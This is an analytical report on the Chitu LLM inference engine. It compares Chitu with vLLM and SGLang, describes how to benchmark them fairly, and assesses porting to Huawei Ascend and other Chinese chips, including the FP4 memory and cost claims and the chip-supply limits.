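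Independent comparisons of engines have mostly left Chitu out. *Bench360* (2025) compared vLLM, SGLang and two others. SGLang produced the most output on two mid-range GPUs, but vLLM was ahead on a more powerful one, the A30, so a sound result for one GPU may not hold for another. *Performance Evaluation of LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, 2026) tested vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, but not Chitu, on an A100, which is close to the A800. Zhang and colleagues did cover Chitu but declined to rank engines by speed, arguing that published figures are not comparable when the model, text lengths, number of users, precision or software version differs.

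In October 2026, Qingcheng.AI said in the promotional article from Mosu Space that its work on Chinese chips had brought "significant" gains in throughput and latency. It gave no figures and did not compare Chitu with vLLM or SGLang, so there is no good public evidence on how Chitu's current version compares with those engines.

The launch results are a poor guide to current performance because inference engines change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *SGLang 0.5.6 on B200 DeepSeek R1 FP4* reports that one SGLang update in December 2025 raised output per GPU from 508 to 907 tokens a second, or 1.79 times, in one R1 test on the same hardware. thu-pacman also announced significant performance improvements in Chitu 0.4.0 in August 2025, and made clusters the focus of version 0.5.0 that December.

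### How to run a fair test

vLLM has been able to run R1's FP8 files on Ampere GPUs since May 2025. A company with A800s can now compare Chitu and vLLM using the same weights on the same three servers, which was impossible in March 2025.

1. **Use the same model, precision and hardware.** Run R1's original FP8 files in both engines, on the same number of GPUs. If an INT8 version is also an option, test it separately so that its effect does not get mixed up with the choice of engine.
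2. **Install current versions.** PyPI's page for Chitu offers version 0.1.2, which is far behind the project's GitHub releases. thu-pacman recommends ready-made software images for quick tests, including one for Ampere GPUs such as the A800.
3. **Turn on CUDA graphs in both engines.** If one runs out of memory, lower the maximum context length and number of simultaneous requests in both before giving up on graphs. Keep a record of all the settings.
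4. **Send both engines the same requests.** vLLM's load-testing command, `vllm bench serve`, can send prompts from a file of real conversations and count failed requests as well as tokens. Chitu's server accepts requests in the widely used OpenAI format, so the same tool should work for both. Discard the first few runs as a warm-up and repeat the rest, because speeds vary from run to run.
5. **Try several batch sizes.** Start with one request and go past the largest number of users expected at once. Record the speed each user gets as well as the total, since a system can have a high total and still be too slow for everyone.
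6. **Measure how long the engine takes to read prompts.** The usual measure is the time to the first token, with prompts as long as the ones users will send. The launch README has no results for this, and its sample benchmark command sets the sequence length to only 10. Engines commonly run prefill without CUDA graphs, so a good decoding result is no guarantee of a good prefill result.
7. **Check accuracy in the same setup.** When vLLM's developers (2026) tested the speed of Qwen3.5, they also ran the GSM8K mathematics problems on all five configurations. Each scored 88%, in line with their reference run. A test like this can catch a serious mistake in a kernel. To find smaller losses in R1, add harder problems that need long chains of reasoning, and compare the scores with those from a BF16 copy or from a machine that supports FP8.

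## Moving to Chinese chips and away from CUDA

The A800s and H20s used in the speed tests are NVIDIA GPUs, which support CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend 910B cannot run CUDA programs, so Chitu's developers had to replace much of its low-level code before the engine could run on them.

The 910B's published specifications are close to those of an A800. According to EvoKernel's *昇腾 910B*, a specification page based mostly on Huawei's own figures, it does 320 trillion BF16 operations a second and twice as many in INT8. It reads its 64 GB of memory at 1.6 trillion bytes a second and has no FP8 or FP4 arithmetic. It can therefore do about 200 BF16 operations for every byte it reads, as can the 40 GB version of the A800, so converting weights during the calculation should have much the same benefits and drawbacks on both chips.

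### What has to be rewritten

The upper layers of an engine, which receive requests and decide which ones to process together, can mostly stay as they are. vLLM's version for Ascend chips is a plugin that replaces the layers underneath. vLLM Ascend's *Release Notes* (2026) show what this work involves.

*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) explains that an Ascend chip has separate cores for matrix multiplication and for simpler operations such as converting number formats. A kernel that converts FP8 weights and then multiplies them therefore has to pass data from one kind of core to the other while keeping both busy. vLLM Ascend's developers also had to break up one multiplication because the chip could not handle a dimension above 65,536.

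**Communication between cards.** A model spread over eight or more cards has to combine partial results at every layer, and a mixture of experts also has to send each token to the cards that hold the experts chosen for it. NVIDIA's library for this is NCCL and Huawei's is HCCL. Huawei also has kernels that combine communication with calculation, so the cards spend less time waiting for each other.

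The engine has to arrange weights in memory in the order that the new chip reads fastest and reserve space for the record of each conversation. It also needs a replacement for CUDA graphs. Huawei's Ascend chips have their own version, but their older software limited how many graphs an engine could record until users updated it.

An engine's list of supported chips is weak evidence of how fast models will run on them. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, AMD's MI355X, which cannot run CUDA either, ran it at only one or two tokens a second per user. AMD's engineers raised throughput more than 100-fold in about a month. According to Shan and colleagues, nearly all of the gain came from replacing general-purpose PyTorch code with dedicated kernels.

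### When Chitu gained support for each chip

In the launch announcement on Laoyaoba, Qingcheng.AI's chief executive, Tang Xiongchao, promised to open-source versions for Chinese chips later. thu-pacman dates them as follows:

| Date | Version | Hardware support |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2025 | 0.1.0 | First release, for NVIDIA GPUs |
| 12 June 2025 | 0.3.5 | "Complete native support" for the Ascend 910B |
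| 28 July 2025 | 0.3.9 | The GLM-4.5 model on the 910B, which the team says it was first to support |
| 1 August 2025 | 0.4.0 | Lists Ascend, NVIDIA, MetaX and Hygon |
| 6 February 2026 | 0.5.1 | Adds Moore Threads |

So full support for the most important Chinese chip came three months after the launch. Support also differs between chips. thu-pacman offers ready-made software images for MetaX and for two generations of Ascend servers, A2 (which uses the 910B) and A3. It lists none for Hygon or Moore Threads, whose users have to follow the developer manual.

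releasealert.dev's *thu-pacman/chitu*, a page that tracks software versions, lists four more releases, 0.5.2 to 0.5.5, and releasealert.dev recorded a release as late as 4 June 2026. Development therefore continued after DeepSeek-V4 came out. But neither listing describes the changes, and it is unclear whether the free edition runs V4. A company that wants V4 should check this before anything else.

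### One server instead of four

Qingcheng.AI's main cost claim is about DeepSeek-V3, which is the same size as R1. Co-founder Tang Shizhi told Tian that one server with eight 910Bs can replace the four servers V3 traditionally needs, cutting the hardware cost from 6 million yuan to 1.5 million.

The memory figures show where the saving comes from. One server has 8 × 64 = 512 GB. At Tang's price of 1.5 million yuan a server, V3 needs at least:

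| Weight format | Memory for weights | Fewest servers | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,342 GB | 3 | 4.5 million yuan |
| FP8 or INT8 | 671 GB | 2 | 3 million yuan |
| FP4 | 336 GB, plus scales | 1 | 1.5 million yuan |

Only FP4 fits on one server. FP4 formats need scales for much smaller groups of weights, so the scales take up more space. A one-byte scale for every 16 weights, a common arrangement, would add 42 GB, for a total of 378 GB. SourcePulse's *chitu by thu-pacman*, a summary of the project, puts the FP4 model at under 400 GB, which is consistent with this estimate.

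The claim therefore compares a 4-bit model with a 16-bit one. Four servers is also a high baseline, since three can hold the BF16 weights, though with only about 8 GB per card to spare. An INT8 version runs on two servers, so the saving over INT8 is half rather than three quarters.

Saying that one server can "replace" four is also too strong. When decoding for a few users, one server might come close to the speed of four, because it has a quarter of the memory bandwidth but reads little more than a quarter of the data. Long prompts would be slower if Chitu converts the FP4 weights to BF16, because one server then has a quarter of the arithmetic speed of four. One server also has only about 110 GB of memory left for conversations, while four servers running BF16 have about 700 GB. A company with many users or long documents would probably need more than one server.

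Converting V3 to FP4 may also reduce its accuracy. DeepSeek released the model in FP8, so its weights have to be rounded again. Excluding the very smallest weights, this rounding can change a weight by up to about 20%, compared with about 6% for FP8. In *国芯+国模之间缺一座“桥”，清程极智连续两年在WAIC架起国产算力跨越之路* (2026), an interview with the company's founders in the Chinese technology outlet Zhidx, Tang criticized INT8 for permanently reducing accuracy, but the one-server version of V3 uses a much coarser format. Models can often tolerate 4-bit weights if the conversion is careful, but Tang gave no accuracy or speed results with the cost claim, and a buyer should ask for both.

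The argument is stronger for V4. According to Shan and colleagues, DeepSeek published V4 with its experts, which make up most of the model, in FP4 and its attention layers in FP8. Converting those weights to BF16 during the calculation loses almost no precision. The smaller model, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters and fits easily on one 910B server. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up about 800 GB even in FP4, so it needs at least two servers.

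### Chitu in use

Tian says brokerages and energy companies use Chitu. At one state-owned energy company, more than 3,500 employees have steady access to AI running entirely on Chinese hardware, and "computing efficiency" rose by nearly 40%. The project won a bronze medal in a 2025 competition for AI applications.

This is Qingcheng.AI's account of its own customer. Tian does not name the energy company or explain what the 40% is relative to, and the 3,500 employees with access could be sending anywhere from a few dozen to several hundred requests at once. The case is reasonable evidence that Chitu is stable enough for daily work in a large organization, but it does not help a buyer choose between Chitu and vLLM.

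### The alternatives on Ascend

vLLM and SGLang both run on Ascend chips, and both can use 4-bit weights there. Their usual method is W4A8, which means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Where the arithmetic is INT8, as in SGLang's version, the 910B can run it at twice its BF16 speed. Chitu's release notes describe converting FP4 to FP8 or BF16, and since the 910B cannot calculate in FP8, that leaves BF16. For long prompts and large batches, W4A8 therefore has an advantage in principle, although it also rounds the activations.

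vLLM Ascend's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, a deployment guide, calls for one server with eight 64 GB cards for an 8-bit version of the model. The software company Alauda has gone lower. Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)* describes a 151 GB version that it tested with vLLM Ascend on eight 910B4 cards, a variant with only 32 GB each. Running large models on old Ascend cards with little memory is therefore not unique to Chitu.

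V4-Pro needs much more hardware. vLLM Ascend's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* specifies four of the 64 GB servers, even with 4-bit weights, which would again cost 6 million yuan at Tang's price.

For R1, SGLang publishes measured speeds on A3 servers, whose cards have 128 GB each:

| Weights and activations | A3 cards | Simultaneous requests | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| W8A8 | 32 | 32 | 18.9 ms |
| W8A8 | 32 | 1,024 | 50 ms |
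| W4A8 | 16 | 416 | 41 ms |
| W4A8 | 8 | 224 | 50.4 ms |

In the last row, one eight-card server gives each of 224 users about 20 tokens a second, with prompts of about 3,500 tokens and answers of about 1,500. These results are not comparable with Chitu's on the A800, since the chips are newer and SGLang had the model draft several tokens ahead. But SGLang's developers publish the full commands, so a company with the same hardware can repeat the tests, and the results are a sensible target for Chitu to beat.

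Chipmakers have also become much faster at supporting new models. When DeepSeek's V3 and R1 came out, only NVIDIA's software worked on the first day, according to Shan and colleagues. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that at least eight Chinese chip suppliers had V4 running on its release day. Huawei supported both V4 models on its A2, A3 and 950 products. Cambricon built its version on vLLM and published the code.

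Support for a new model can still be incomplete on the day it is released. With vLLM Ascend's original V4 image, users needed a patch, Ascend-SACT's *DeepSeek-V4 Flash Agentic 增强补丁*, to let the model call external tools. Later images included it. At the end of June, vLLM Ascend's developers still listed serious faults with other models. One two-server setup could hang or crash after 10 to 20 minutes under load, and one GLM configuration could give inaccurate answers. Anyone moving to Ascend should plan for long tests under realistic load, whichever engine they choose.

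FlagOS, the open-source project that had offered R1 in BF16 for MetaX chips, avoids rewriting every kernel for every chip. Its developers replaced 90% to 100% of the CUDA operations that V4-Flash needs with their own, and use a compiler to translate these for each chip, according to 环球网's *智源 FlagOS 完成 DeepSeek V4 多芯片适配 ,AI 算力适配获新突破*. They had the model running on at least eight kinds of chips and prepared versions in FP8 and BF16, but the BF16 version takes up about 568 GB, too much for one server with eight 64 GB cards.

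### Should China have its own engine?

Tang gives both technical and strategic reasons for building a separate engine. Foreign engines are designed around NVIDIA's chips, Tang told Zhidx, and adapting one to Chinese hardware is like turning an oven into a steamer to make steamed buns. It works, but it is poor value, and building a proper steamer would be better. In the interview with Tian, Tang argued that relying too heavily on foreign open-source software would leave China's inference technology in a passive position and squeeze out domestic engines.

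The technical argument for a separate engine is weaker than it sounds, because the kernels and communication code that largely determine speed are new in both Chitu and vLLM Ascend. vLLM Ascend uses its own operators for Huawei's chips and keeps vLLM mainly for the layers above them. A separate engine could still be faster if those upper layers are built on assumptions that suit NVIDIA hardware. To show that, Qingcheng.AI would need to publish a comparison of Chitu and vLLM Ascend running the same model at the same precision on the same 910B server.

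The main argument for adapting vLLM is that every new model needs work in every engine, and vLLM and SGLang have far more developers to do it than Chitu. Even NVIDIA, whose team is much larger than thu-pacman's, struggled to keep its own engine, TensorRT-LLM, up to date. Shan and colleagues found that one of its kernels was written for a layer width of 4,096, while V4-Pro's is 7,168. NVIDIA's engineers removed the check that caught the mismatch, and for more than a week the engine could produce corrupted output without crashing.

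The strategic argument has some merit, but open-source licenses weaken it. A Chinese company can keep using and changing the copy of vLLM it already has, whatever happens to the main project. But it could lose influence over future versions and easy access to other people's work.

Chitu also contains some foreign code, although the company claims to have written all of the software itself. The repository includes whole third-party components as well as functions the team adapted from other engines. thu-pacman labels the borrowed code with its licenses, so a buyer with strict rules on foreign code can check what is there.

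### Chips that can calculate in FP8 and FP4

Huawei's Ascend 950 generation can calculate in both FP8 and FP4. Its two versions are the 950PR, for prefill, and the 950DT, which has faster memory and is for decoding and training. In June 2026, vLLM Ascend added support for running V4 on the 950 and for MXFP4 weights, so a company with these chips has little need for Chitu's conversion method.

Older chips have a greater need for Chitu's format conversion now that some models are published partly in FP4. Tang told Zhidx in July that the great majority of Chinese accelerators still had no FP4 or FP8 arithmetic. Converting FP4 weights to BF16 in advance quadruples their memory use, whereas converting FP8 weights doubles it. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs have FP8 arithmetic but not FP4, so Chitu's conversion from FP4 to FP8 suits chips of that kind.

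So the method will probably stay useful as long as companies keep their 910Bs, which could be years. But INT8 and W4A8 versions are available for the same cards, and a company should compare all three.

### What software can replace

Software has made inference much less dependent on CUDA. According to Shan and colleagues, Huawei chips have served part of DeepSeek's official API since V4's release day. A commercial service can therefore practically run a leading Chinese model without NVIDIA hardware. Huawei, DeepSeek and the vLLM community deserve most of the credit, and Chitu is one of several engines that make this possible on older cards.

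Leaving CUDA can mean depending on another supplier. Kernels written for CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, do not run on MetaX or Hygon chips. Huawei has been open-sourcing CANN since August 2025, which helps, but a company that wants to switch chips freely would benefit more from software that supports several kinds, such as Chitu or FlagOS.

Software can also make better use of scarce foreign GPUs. Mosu Space reports that Qingcheng.AI has tested systems that use different chips for prefill and decoding. The company says that Chinese cards gave better value for prefill than NVIDIA's high-end Hopper cards. This is plausible because prefill depends more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth, but the company published no figures. A system that combines Chinese and foreign chips still needs some foreign ones, though fewer.

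An inference engine can't make up for a shortage of chips. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek warned at V4's release that throughput would be limited until Ascend 950PR systems shipped at scale in the second half of the year. V4 already ran on the chips, so the constraint was supply rather than software. In August, DeepSeek announced large price increases for its API. That same month, 证券时报's interview *清程极智师天麾：AI产品告别“唯功能论” Token成本成为落地新标尺* described GPU production as severely limited. In it, Qingcheng.AI co-founder Shi Tianhui said that better software could get 1.5 or even 2 times the performance out of each card.

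That would be a large gain for one company, but it would not add any chips, and better software also speeds up NVIDIA's newest chips. Shan and colleagues report that software updates alone raised V4's output for the same power by about 1.7 times in six weeks on the B200, an NVIDIA GPU two years newer than the Hopper generation.

Memory is a similar constraint. Storing V3 in FP4 reduces the memory each copy takes up, but every new accelerator still needs fast memory chips, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since December 2024.

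Chitu has even less effect on training, because it is an inference engine and its conversion method saves memory without reducing arithmetic. Chinese developers have made progress on training by other means. Z.ai said it trained GLM-5.2 using only Huawei chips (Hong, *Z.ai unveils GLM-5.2 trained with only Huawei chips without Nvidia*). The model scored 74.4 on FrontierSWE, a test of long software projects, close to the 75.1 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Training a strong model on Chinese chips is therefore possible, but the number of such models China can train still depends on how many chips Huawei and its competitors can make.
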